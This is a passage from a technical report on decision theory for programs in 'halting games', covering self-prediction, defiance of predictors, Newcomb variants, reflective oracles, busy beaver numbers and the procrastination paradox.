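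But the substitution works only where the agent can recognize that the game refers to it. Suppose the companion in the 10/1/0 game is a rewritten version of the agent that always acts as the agent does. Substituting a constant for the player leaves the companion's code unchanged, so the table again includes the two impossible payments of 0. Slepnev answered the reader that his proof-searching agent would notice a second program that provably returns the same value. To do so, the agent has to reason about what its own code does, and enough such reasoning will also tell it whether it halts.

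Abram Demski pressed this difficulty in his exchange with Taylor. An agent can't know by default how source code relates to behaviour. It has to compute this, but an agent that ignores its own code is supposed to set aside the results of computation. Dai found a similar problem in his own theory. His *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* includes a 2011 note about a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player has to decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps while the other has vastly more time. The player with more time is likely to simulate the other while working out what its options would lead to, and it may then know the other's move before it has settled on a policy. Demski and Garrabrant add that the whole approach assumes an earlier self who could foresee every possibility, whereas a real agent has to think of new ones.

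The approach therefore gives clear advice to a programmer, who has time to compare codes. An agent that follows it while running must reason enough to recognise its companion but not so much that it predicts itself, and no one has given a general rule for how much reasoning that is.

### Letting the code vary with the choice

Taylor's second alternative, which she prefers, is policy-dependent source code. A robot learns that its code is A, takes action X, and later considers what would have happened if it had taken Y. Code A produces X, so a robot that took Y would have had some other code, say B, and would have read B when it inspected itself. The imagined world contains no contradiction, because the robot in it runs B rather than A.

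Spurious proofs then no longer mislead the agent. A proof that code A never halts doesn't show what would happen if the player halted, because a player that halted wouldn't have had code A. For the same reason, Taylor thinks the agent no longer needs the rule against self-prediction. This approach requires an unusual view of causes, in which what the agent reads about itself at the start depends on what it does afterwards. If the robot had code B, its programmers must have written B, and something earlier must have led them to do so.

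Demski doubts that such worlds are a good guide to action. He gives the example of an agent that has faced the five-and-ten problem many times and has learned to take the ten. To evaluate taking the five, it has to imagine having a program that takes the five despite this experience. The worlds that contain such programs may differ from the real one in many other ways, and some may be very rewarding, so the agent might take the five in order to be the kind of program found in them. Taylor replied that the alternative is even stranger, since the agent has to imagine that an unchanged, payoff-maximising program picks the smaller payoff. She grants that her proposal isn't yet a worked-out theory.

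In halting games, the ranking that Taylor's proposal gives depends on the details of the imagined world. (This application of the proposal is original.) Take the 10/1/0 matching game and an agent K that runs on. Suppose first that the game's description defines the companion as whoever is playing. If K had halted, it would have had different code, its companion would have been itself, and it would have received 10, so the proposal correctly ranks halting above running on. Now suppose that the description quotes K's code instead. If K had halted, it would have been another program, B, and the description would still have listed its companion as K, which runs on. B would have received 0, whereas K receives 1. But if the designer of the game copies the player's code into the description, it would have quoted B, and B would have received 10. Taylor's proposal keeps the imagined world free of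 contradictions, but it gives no ranking in this second case until someone specifies what the designer would have done.

### Whether anything is left to decide

One could also give up the comparison between actions. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, a reader called Shmi argued that an agent in the five-and-ten problem would examine its algorithm, see that it leads to taking the ten, and stop there. An agent that took the five would be a different agent, so there is no need to ask what would have happened if this one had taken it, and Löb's theorem causes no trouble. Shmi said this means giving up the delusion of making conscious decisions.

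Nesov replied by asking what happens if the agent sees that its algorithm leads to the ten and takes the five instead. A programmer could write such an agent, since an algorithm can respond to a prediction of its own action in any way. If it does the opposite of every prediction it receives, all of those predictions will be wrong. Shmi answered that this only calls for a better way of analysing algorithms, but diagonalisation rules out an analyser that works on every algorithm, just as it rules out a general halting tester.

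Shmi is right that no run ever departs from its code, and an agent that believed otherwise would be mistaken. But the advice to examine the algorithm and stop there is flawed, because the examination is part of the algorithm. The simulator never finishes examining itself, while the proof searcher finds a proof that it halts, and then halts. The result therefore depends on the method of examination the programmer wrote into the code.

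Shmi's view also doesn't explain what went wrong in the halting version of five-and-ten. That agent found a valid proof and acted on it, as its code required, and on Shmi's account there is no other outcome to compare with the 5 it earned. Yet Slepnev's agent, given the same payments, earns 10. We can still call the first agent a worse program for this game without appealing to impossible worlds, because both programs exist and have definite earnings. That criticism applies to whoever wrote the program. Whether it also applies to the agent depends on whether its search through its options counts as choosing, even though its code fixed the result from the start.

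## Games that reward defying a prediction

If an agent's code determines whether it halts, another program might read that code and predict whether the agent will halt. A game can reward the agent for making that prediction false. In the defiance game, the companion is a predictor that reads the agent's code and the game description, then prints either "halts" or "runs on". The agent receives 10 if it does the opposite of what the predictor printed, and 0 otherwise. An agent can win this game because the predictor can print something false, whereas every agent loses the opposite game against its own run. Suppose for now that the predictor has a limited number of steps and prints "halts" if it runs out, so that there is always a prediction.

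How well an agent does depends on whether it knows the prediction before it acts. The predictor may announce the prediction or keep it secret, but an agent can sometimes work out a secret prediction.

### Announced predictions

An announced prediction is part of the agent's input, and an agent can respond to it in four ways (the table is original):

| Agent's rule | Hears "halts" | Hears "runs on" | Announcements that come true |
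|---|---|---|---|
| Always halt | halts | halts | "halts" |
| Always run on | runs on | runs on | "runs on" |
| Obey | halts | runs on | both |
| Defy | runs on | halts | neither |

The defier always earns 10. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the predictor's task as P = A, where P is the prediction and A is the action. Against a defier, the task becomes P = not-P, which has no solution. Against an agent that obeys, which they call a fatalist, it becomes P = P, which every prediction satisfies. These are the equations of the opposite game and the matching game, respectively.

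More knowledge or speed wouldn't help the predictor. It can work out that announcing "halts" will make the defier run on, but if it announces "runs on", the defier halts. A third program can predict the defier correctly by running the predictor and reversing its output, provided that the defier never learns of this prediction. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that an observer outside a deterministic universe could predict everything in it, but no part of the universe could. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael asks what would happen if an intelligence that knew the position and momentum of every particle had to tell its prediction to a machine built to act against any prediction revealed to it.

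### Secret predictions and Scriven's argument

If the prediction is secret and the agent can't work it out, the agent can't respond to it. The predictor can then run the agent's code to see what it does, at least if the agent halts or enters a loop that the predictor recognises, so the agent earns 0. If the agent has random bits that the predictor can't see, it can halt with probability one half and earn 5 on average.

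Secrecy therefore seems to save predictability. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that it often doesn't, because someone with the same information as the predictor can make the same prediction. He calls a person "contrapredictive" if proving the predictor wrong matters more to them than anything they could gain by choosing one option over another. Suppose that such a person, C, knows what information the predictor has and can work out its consequences before choosing. The argument then runs as follows:

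1. Assume that the information implies that C will choose option a, and that this is true.
2. C can work out the same implication, so C knows that the predictor expects a.
3. C therefore chooses something else, which contradicts the assumption.

So the information implies either a false prediction or none, and the predictor can't rationally predict C's choice. Scriven thinks this is a worse problem for psychology than the familiar one that announcing a prediction can make it false: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He adds that a programmer could easily make a computer contrapredictive.

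Scriven also calculates how much C gains by working out the prediction. If C chose at random among n options, the predictor would have a 1/n chance of being right, and working out the prediction removes that chance. The defiance game has two options, so an agent that can compute the prediction earns 10 instead of the average of 5 it would earn by choosing at random.

One objection is that we can predict C, since C will do the opposite of the prediction. Scriven replies that this tells us little when there are many options. But a halting game has only two, so anyone who knows the prediction knows what the defier will do. Scriven also notes that with n options, C can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong. If one predictor prints "halts" and another prints "runs on", no agent can defy both.

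In a deterministic world, complete information implies what C will do, so Rummens and Cuypers reject the conclusion that the information implies no true prediction. The predictor's attempt to derive this prediction and act on it fails because the attempt is an event in the same world and affects what C does. In the defiance game, the agent's code and the predictor's code together determine whether the agent halts, even when the predictor prints the wrong answer.

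### Whether both programs can finish

In their 1966 reply to Scriven, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out that his argument needs both the predictor and C to finish their calculations. If the predictor can't finish, its failure shows only that it was too weak. If C can't finish, C never learns which prediction to defy. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumes that each can do enough for both to finish, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

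Step counts show why the premise fails. (The numbers are an original example.) Suppose the agent simulates the predictor and does the opposite of what the predictor prints, or halts if the agent runs out of steps first. The predictor simulates the agent and prints what the agent does, or prints "halts" if the predictor runs out of steps first. Each program needs 10 steps to simulate one step of the other.

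| Predictor's steps | Agent's steps | What happens | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | The agent gets through 100 of the predictor's steps, gives up and halts. The predictor sees this after about 10,000 steps and prints "halts". | 0 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | The predictor gets through 100 of the agent's steps, gives up and prints "halts". The agent sees this after about 10,000 steps and runs on. | 10 |
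| 5,000 | 5,000 | Each gets through 500 of the other's steps and gives up. The predictor prints "halts", and the agent halts. | 0 |

When both have 5,000 steps, the predictor is right only by luck, because it would have been wrong if the agent's rule had been to keep running after giving up. Larger budgets would not let both simulations succeed. If the agent decides after *a* steps, the predictor needs at least 10*a* steps to simulate it up to that decision. The agent would then need at least 100*a* steps to simulate the predictor up to its output, but it decided after only *a* steps.

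A cleverer method than simulation wouldn't help the predictor either, because the agent would defy any prediction it worked out in time, however the predictor reached it, and so make it incorrect. The predictor also can't escape by expecting defiance and reversing its answer, because, as Lewis and Richardson note, the agent replicates whatever prediction the predictor ends up with. They take Scriven's argument as a proof that the Compatibility Premise is false.

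The premise is easy to accept by mistake. For any agent, some predictor has enough steps to predict it, and for any predictor, some agent has enough steps to defy it. It doesn't follow that one agent can defy every predictor. Turing's proof likewise builds a new program against each halting tester. Similarly, every agent loses some game that another agent could win. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor fails against someone, and reject only Scriven's stronger claim that there is someone no predictor could predict.

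Rummens and Cuypers object that the paradox has nothing to do with speed. They require the predictor to commit to a prediction at a fixed time before the action and reveal it, so that the agent always has time to react. They are right about announced predictions, which the agent can read in one step. But their argument doesn't show that an agent can defy a secret prediction when it has to compute that prediction itself and the predictor has far more steps.

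Scriven could also give the agent unlimited time. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and neither would ever finish. They dismiss this case because they don't think endless calculation is possible even in principle. In a halting game, though, running forever is one of the two possible behaviours. This application to halting games is original. If both programs simulate each other without a limit, the agent runs on and the predictor prints nothing. The payment then depends on how the rules treat silence. If the predictor signals "halts" by halting and "runs on" by never halting, as a companion in an ordinary opposite game would, the agent has done what the predictor signalled and earns 0. If silence counts as a failed prediction, the agent earns 10.

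### Lloyd on deciders that predict themselves

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses related arguments about programs that try to predict their own decisions. He models a decider as a program that takes a description of a problem and answers yes or no, or never answers. No method can predict, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will answer and what its answer will be, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

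Real deciders have limited time, so Lloyd adds a second argument, adapted from a theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns. Each decider gets T steps, where T depends on the length of its code and its input, and giving no answer in that time counts as "no". A predictor can then find any decider's answer by running it for T steps. But no general method can always predict the answer within T steps. If one did, a decider g could use it to predict decider number k's answer to problem k and give the opposite answer, also within T steps. Given its own number, g would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

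Lloyd concludes that a decider can't in general know its decision without a process at least as involved as making it. He thinks this explains why people feel free, even if everything they do is determined. His "Turing test" consists of four questions: whether one is a decider, reasons in a way that a computer could simulate, can model oneself and others, and can predict one's own decisions. Anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe in their own free will. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself, but Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system could pass.

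This conclusion goes further than the theorems, which prove that every general method of prediction fails on some decisions, but not that a particular agent can't foresee a particular decision. An agent that prints "I will halt" and then halts has predicted itself correctly. Lloyd concedes that many decisions are predictable, and recalls that his wife always knew what he would order at a Santa Fe restaurant while he was still studying the menu. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) likewise notes that it is easy to tell whether most programs met in practice halt, but does not treat the general result as less important for that reason.

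Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, object that the speed of a prediction has no bearing on freedom. They imagine scanning a cook and his flat in the evening, locking the scan and a computer in a safe, and letting the computer simulate what he'll make for breakfast. Whether the simulation finishes before or after breakfast seems irrelevant to whether he chose freely. At most, then, Lloyd has explained why people seem free to themselves. Krumm and Müller suggest asking instead whether the simulation has to reproduce the thoughts that led to the cook's choice. They conjecture that, for most programs, any universal computer that reproduces the program's outputs must simulate the program step by step. If so, the program is in a sense the source of its outputs wherever someone computes them. They haven't proved this or settled on an exact formulation.

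### When computing the prediction costs money

An agent with more steps than its predictor wins the defiance game, but in Newcomb's problem the same advantage can lower its payoff. In an original halting version of Newcomb's problem, the agent receives 10 if the predictor printed "halts", and a further 1 if the agent keeps running.

| | Predictor prints "halts" | Predictor prints "runs on" |
|---|---|---|
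| **Agent halts** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent runs on** | 11 | 1 |

Suppose the agent simulates the predictor before acting. Whatever the simulation predicts, running on earns 1 more than halting, so the agent runs on. The predictor may have too few steps to follow the simulation, but it can determine from the agent's code that the agent runs on in either case. It prints "runs on", and the agent earns 1. An agent that always halts would have earned 10.

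Decision theorists call this problem "agent simulates predictor". *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits Slepnev with a formal model and compares two versions of it. Both use PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that PA proves only truths. The predictor fills the closed box with 1,000,000 if it proves that the agent will take only that box. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds.

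In the successful version, the predictor searches all proofs in PA, while the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a limit. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes only the closed box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent therefore knows that the prediction will match its action, without knowing what the prediction is. It proves that taking only the closed box yields 1,000,000, so it takes only that box. Because the agent's run is finite, PA can prove what it did, so the predictor fills the box.

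The failing version swaps the proof systems, so the predictor has the limited search in ZFC and the agent searches all of PA. The agent would need something like a halting oracle to know when one of these endless searches has failed and move on to the next. PA can trace the predictor's finite run to prove whether the closed box is full. PA then proves that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000 if the box is full, or 1,000 if it's empty, and the agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor proves this in ZFC and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets 1,000.

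A commenter on that post points out that the agent can't prove that the predictor's proof system is consistent, so it has no proof that the predictor is reliable. The commenter says that taking both boxes may therefore be right given what the agent can prove, but still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box yields 0 and never proves that it yields 1,000,000. The comparison is simpler for a programmer, because the second agent ends up with 999,000 less.

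LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists Nesov's post *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*. The diagonal method makes an agent do the opposite of any prediction it derives about itself. Like the rule against self-prediction, it prevents the agent's own proof system, S, from proving what the agent will decide, but others who know that S proves only truths can still predict the decision. This suits Newcomb's problem, where an agent does well if the predictor can foresee its action while the agent still treats both actions as open.

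However, the method doesn't help an agent that can compute the prediction. (This argument is original.) If S proved both that the predictor is right and that it prints "halts", S would also prove that the agent halts, and the agent would then keep running. So if S proves only true statements, it can't prove both. An agent that traces the predictor's run therefore has no proof that the predictor is right, as in the failing version above. To earn 10 by reasoning from the predictor's reliability, the agent must avoid tracing that run, for example by searching only proofs too short to contain it.

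### A defier that never halts

*Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) puts an agent that defies predictions into Newcomb's problem. The agent, Marion, takes both boxes after predicting that the closed box is full, and only the closed box after predicting that it's empty. If the box is full, Marion takes both, so the predictor should have left it empty. But if it's empty, Marion takes only the closed box, so the predictor should have filled it. If Marion and the predictor keep following each other's reasoning, neither ever finishes.

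Slimepriestess sees this as a way to stop the predictor from winning, but Marion doesn't win either, because an agent that never finishes can't take a box. In the halting version of Newcomb's problem, Marion would run on and, if the rules count silence as "runs on", earn 1. Slimepriestess fixes this by adding a clause that makes Marion take only the closed box if following the rule would never end. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, so Marion gets 1,000,000.

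Commenters objected that no program can always tell whether a calculation will end, so Marion would need a time limit in practice. They also objected that Newcomb's problem stipulates that the predictor succeeds, so an agent able to foil it is not facing Newcomb's problem. Both objections seem right. With time limits, the outcome depends on who can run more steps, as it did for Lewis and Richardson.

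Another commenter replaced the simulations with proof searches. This Marion takes both boxes if PA proves that the closed box is full, and otherwise takes only the closed box. The predictor fills the closed box if it proves that Marion takes only that box. The commenter guessed that neither would find a proof, so Marion would take only the closed box and find it empty, which is the worst outcome. The guess is correct, assuming that PA proves only truths and that something like a halting oracle reports when a search fails. The following derivation is original. To fill the box, the predictor has to prove that PA doesn't prove the box is full. But if the predictor's proof system were inconsistent, it would prove everything, the predictor would fill the box, and PA could prove this by checking the predictor's work. So if the predictor's system proved that PA has no such proof, it would also prove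 its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

This argument also applies to stronger proof systems, so using one would not help the predictor, contrary to what the commenter thought. Limiting Marion's search does help, because the predictor can then trace the whole search, prove that it fails, and fill the box. Marion then takes the 1,000,000.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

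Under time limits, one program can out-compute another, but two players with unlimited computing power still can't both predict each other. A halting oracle doesn't change this, because it only answers questions about programs that don't consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical oracle that also answers questions about programs that do consult it, and avoids contradictions by answering some of them at random.

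A query consists of a program M, which may itself consult the oracle and toss coins, and a probability p. The oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If it's exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities. The oracle draws a new answer for each call, so repeating another program's query reveals how likely each answer was, but not which one that program received.

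Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If 1 − x were greater than one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Then x would be 1, and 1 − x would be 0.
- If 1 − x were less than one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. Then x would be 0, and 1 − x would be 1.

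Both are contradictions, so x is one half, the probability the program asks about, and the program outputs 1 half the time. Similarly, a program that asks about a probability of 0.3 and reverses the answer outputs 1 with probability 0.3. A program that asks about one half and repeats the answer can consistently output 1 always, never or half the time, so it resembles the truth-teller with a random option added. These two variations are original to this report.

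Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can meet these conditions for all queries at once. Their simpler proof covers a finite set of queries whose programs make only queries from that set, and only a limited number of times. It turns the oracle into a game in which each query has a player who picks the oracle's answer. The player's payoff for answering 0 is p, and the payoff for answering 1 is the probability that M outputs 1, given how the other players answer. The player therefore does best to answer 1 if that probability is above p and 0 if it's below, which is what the oracle must do. A program can repeat a query and must get independent answers, so the game includes extra players who copy each original player's probabilities. By Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The players' probabilities at the equilibrium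 define a consistent oracle.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. It writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. For example, if action 0 has utility 1 and action 1 has utility 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes action 0. When several such agents play a game together, their strategies form an equilibrium.

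To play the defiance game this way, both sides must output 1 or 0 instead of halting or running forever. The game then becomes Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the outputs match and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players output 1 with probability 1/2. The defier earns 5 on average, as it did with secret random bits, although each side now knows everything about the other except how its random choices will turn out.

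The translation into outputs is necessary because the oracle's conditions apply only to programs that halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. In an original example, a program asks the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. It runs forever if the answer is 1 and outputs 1 if the answer is 0. The oracle can't always answer 0, because the program would then always output 1 and the correct answer would be 1. But if the oracle answers 1 with any probability above 0, the program runs forever with that same probability, and the conditions no longer apply to it. Any such probability is therefore allowed, not just one half. Reflective oracles can settle games about what programs output, but they don't decide whether programs halt.

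### Wyeth's agent that predicts itself

Reflective oracles also make it possible to describe an ideal agent that learns about itself. AIXI, a model of an ideal agent associated with Marcus Hutter, has unlimited computing power, considers every computable environment that could be producing its observations, and plans for the highest expected reward. But AIXI itself isn't computable, so it isn't guaranteed to be able to learn to predict an agent like itself. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an AIXI-like agent a reflective oracle, which lets it treat its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. The agent plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions.

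Wyeth asks what would happen if this agent read its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its future decisions, which raises a problem for evidential decision theory, because conditioning on an action of probability 0 means dividing by zero. The agent avoids this by giving every finite sequence of actions and observations a probability above 0. But Wyeth leaves open how the agent behaves when learning pushes the probability of some actions very close to 0.

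Predicting its own actions can also make the agent too cautious. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it isn't sure it would swim, it may never jump in, and so never find out whether it would. Wyeth proposed a theorem that, in deterministic environments, an agent that is nearly certain of both the environment and its own way of choosing does nearly as well as possible. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it wouldn't take, and he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

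## Games that pay more for halting later

The earlier halting games pay an agent according to whether it halts, regardless of how many steps it takes. The latest-halting game has no companion, and it pays an agent 1 for every step it completes before halting, or nothing if it never halts. An agent can therefore earn any finite amount by choosing when to halt.

### No best time to halt

No behaviour is best in this game. If an agent halts after a million steps, an otherwise identical agent that waits one step longer earns 1 more, and the same is true for every other halting time. An agent that always waits one step longer never halts, so it earns 0, which is less than it would have earned by halting after the first step.

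An agent can't avoid this problem by knowing its own code, as an original example shows. Suppose an agent tries to work out from its code when it will halt, and plans to halt one step later. Any halting time it computed would be wrong, because it would then halt later than that. If its method never gives a wrong answer, the method gives this agent no answer, so the agent never halts and earns 0.

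The doubling box is an older puzzle of the same kind. A sealed box holds a token worth 1 unit of utility, and its contents double every day until its immortal owner opens it. The owner would always gain by waiting another day, but an owner who never opens the box gets nothing. Capping utility doesn't solve the problem. If the box is worth 5 on the first day, 7.5 on the second, 8.75 on the third, and so on towards a limit of 10, waiting another day is still always better.

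Both versions have a utility function without a maximum. In the capped version, this is because the value of opening the box approaches 10 as the opening gets later, but never opening it is worth 0. If never opening it were worth 10, that would be the best option. In the uncapped version, giving a finite value to never opening the box would not create a maximum, because some late opening would be worth more.

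Tossing a coin doesn't give the owner a best strategy either. Suppose the owner tosses a fair coin each day and opens the box on the first heads. The owner has a 1/2 chance of opening it on the first day, when it is worth 1, a 1/4 chance of opening it on the second day, when it is worth 2, and so on. Each day adds 1/2 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite, although the owner is certain to receive a finite amount. But an owner who makes the same tosses and opens the box one day after the first heads always receives twice as much.

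### Is perfect rationality impossible here?

*The Number Choosing Game*, by the pseudonymous casebash (2016), describes a game without waiting. A player names any finite number and receives that much utility, and the rules compensate the player for the time it takes to name a long number. Naming x + 1 yields more utility than naming x, so no choice is best. casebash defines perfect rationality as maximising utility, and concludes that no perfectly rational agent can exist in this game. The result doesn't depend on unlimited utility, because it also holds in a version where the player may name any number below 100.

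Several readers thought the problem itself was flawed. Vaniver compared it to linear programming, a method for finding the largest value of a quantity under constraints. A linear programming problem has no solution, at least one best solution, or no upper limit. In the last case, Vaniver argued, the right response is to report that there is no limit and move on. Another reader, Silver_Swift, answered that the player still has to pick a number. Richard Kennaway replied that nobody has to pick one, because the situation isn't real.

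That reply doesn't work for the latest-halting game. A program can't decline to play, because it either halts after some number of steps or runs forever, and the rules assign a payment in each case. The game is therefore well-posed, even though no agent earns the most.

A reader called dxu objected that casebash had assumed the conclusion, since a utility maximiser can't exist where there is no maximum utility. gjm accepted that no action in the game is optimal, but saw no reason to define rationality as always taking the optimal action, since one action can be more rational than another even if none is the most rational. gjm's view seems the best reading of the dispute. casebash's conclusion follows from the definition, but meeting that definition is mathematically impossible in this game, so failing to meet it isn't a defect in an agent.

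In the same discussion, one reader claimed that a player should keep adding digits forever, because the player can always get more by continuing and has not lost at any point. Slider answered that the game doesn't offer infinite utility, and that someone who never finishes gets 0, which is less than they would get for a two-digit number. In a halting game, Slider is clearly right. The rules base the payment on the whole run, so an agent that never halts earns 0 even though it doesn't fail at any particular step.

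### The longest run a program can have

The latest-halting game does have a best agent if we limit the length of its code, because there are only finitely many programs within the limit. Among those that halt on a fixed input, at least one takes the most steps.

This limit would be easy to calculate if programs had a fixed amount of memory. A machine with b bits of memory, including its position in its program, has 2ᵇ possible configurations. If it returns to an earlier configuration, it repeats itself forever, so it halts within 2ᵇ steps or never. But agents in halting games have unlimited memory, so they need not repeat a configuration.

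In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó turned the search for the longest run into a competition between Turing machines, which read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves, and which state it enters next. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting, when started on a tape of zeros. Radó also counted the ones left on the tape, which gives a second series of busy beaver numbers. An agent in a halting game receives an input, while these machines start without one, but a machine with extra states can write the input on the tape first.

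| States | Longest finite run, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 |

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether another could run longer and still halt. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that none can, so 47,176,870 is the value for five states. The paper comes from an online collaboration in which most contributors have no academic affiliation. They reduced the problem to 181,385,789 machines and determined whether each one halts, and the proof assistant Coq checked their proof. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs that they never halt. One of these enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

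For six states, only a lower bound is known. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the contributor mxdys found the current record machine in June 2025. The bound starts with 10↑↑8, a tower of eight tens in which each ten is the exponent of the one below. That number is the height of a second tower of tens, and the value of the second tower is the height of a third. As of August 2026, *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) counted 1,094 six-state machines whose halting was still unsettled. Whether one six-state machine, Antihydra, halts depends on the answer to a problem like the Collatz conjecture. That unproved conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number with three times itself plus 1 always leads to 1.

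No program computes S(n) for every n. Blanchard and colleagues explain that such a program would solve the halting problem, because we could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps and conclude that it never halts if it is still running. Harland (2026) notes in *Analysing Busy Beaver Machines (Or How to Find Ossified Ocelots)* that the classic proof shows the busy beaver function grows faster than any computable function.

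A similar argument, original to this report, shows why an agent can't use its limit to decide when to halt. Let L be the longest finite run of any program of the agent's length on its input. If the agent computed L, counted to it and then halted, it would have run for more than L steps, which contradicts the definition of L. This contradiction doesn't arise for an agent that only prints a number. But adding instructions to count to that number would make the agent only slightly longer, so the number must be below the limit for programs of that new length.

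An agent can still run for the maximum number of steps possible at its size without computing that number. Marxen and Buntrock's machine halts after 47,176,870 steps, the most for any five-state machine that halts, although nothing in its five states represents that number. A programmer who entered it in the latest-halting game would have had the best five-state agent decades before anyone could prove it was the best.

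### Waiting as long as a short proof allows

An agent that doesn't know its limit can still wait for an extremely long time and then halt. It can choose a program that provably halts, run it, and halt when the program does. The proof can be much shorter than the run. For example, a few lines prove that a program counting to a billion-digit number will finish. Busy beaver researchers depend on such proofs because they can't run their record machines to the end. Harland mentions a six-state machine that halts after about 10³⁶⁵³⁶ steps, and develops a way to prove the result of a long stretch of a run without carrying out every step.

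The following agent, an original construction, waits at least as long as any short proof allows:

```
for each text p of at most k characters:
    if p is a proof in PA that some program P halts:
        run P until it halts
halt
```

There are only finitely many texts of at most k characters, so the agent reaches its last line if every program it starts halts. By then it has run every program that PA can prove halts in a proof of at most k characters, so it has run for longer than any of them. Its own code can be short, because a few characters are enough to describe a very large k.

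If PA is never wrong about halting, it has no proof of k or fewer characters that this agent halts. If it had one, the agent would find it and run a copy of itself. Like the simulator, the agent would then never halt, so the proof would be wrong. Because the agent's run is finite, PA proves that it halts, but every such proof is longer than k characters.

The strategy assumes that whenever PA proves that a program halts, the program really does. PA's consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a system that is consistent if PA is, because a contradiction in it would yield a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the new system has a short proof that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will halt. If that proof fits within the length limit, an agent that relied on this system would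 start the search, never finish it, and earn 0.

An agent that uses a stronger proof system can wait longer before halting. The set theory ZFC proves that PA is never wrong about halting, so it has a short proof that the agent above halts, even for some enormous values of k. An agent that searches proofs in ZFC can therefore outlast the PA agent with a much smaller limit on proof length. But there is no best system, because someone who trusts a system S also has reason to trust S together with the axiom "if S proves that a program halts, it halts", and the larger system can prove that longer runs halt. The programmer again has an endless series of better options, but this time the risk that one of the systems proves something false grows along the series.

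An agent might also look for a proof that it has reached its limit. This is much harder than proving that it halts, because the proof has to show that every program of the same size that runs longer never halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a 215-state machine that checks every possible proof in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove this. Assuming that ZF is also sound, it can't prove the value of any busy beaver number from the 215th on. The first one it can't prove is between the 6th and the 215th. The first known machine whose behaviour ZF can't settle, from May 2016, had 7,910 states, and the record fell to 215 in October 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF can't prove the value of the 20th busy beaver number and that PA can't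 prove the value of the 10th.

### The procrastination paradox

The proof-searching agent chooses in advance which programs to wait for. An agent could instead decide again at every step, waiting whenever it can prove that it will halt later. Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* shows how such an agent can fail even when it gains nothing by waiting.

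Their agent's goal is that someone presses a button, and it doesn't matter when. At each step, the agent either presses the button or does nothing, in which case the same code faces the same situation at the next step. Pressing is its default. It does nothing only if it finds a proof that this is at least as good as pressing. The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent doesn't press the button now.
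2. At the next step, it either presses the button or has found a proof that waiting again is just as good.
3. Whatever it proves is true, so in both cases the button gets pressed eventually.
4. Waiting is therefore as good as pressing now.

So the agent waits. It finds the same argument at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

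The mistake is in the third step, which requires a proof system that proves that all its own theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, such a system proves every statement, including the agent's false conclusion that waiting is harmless.

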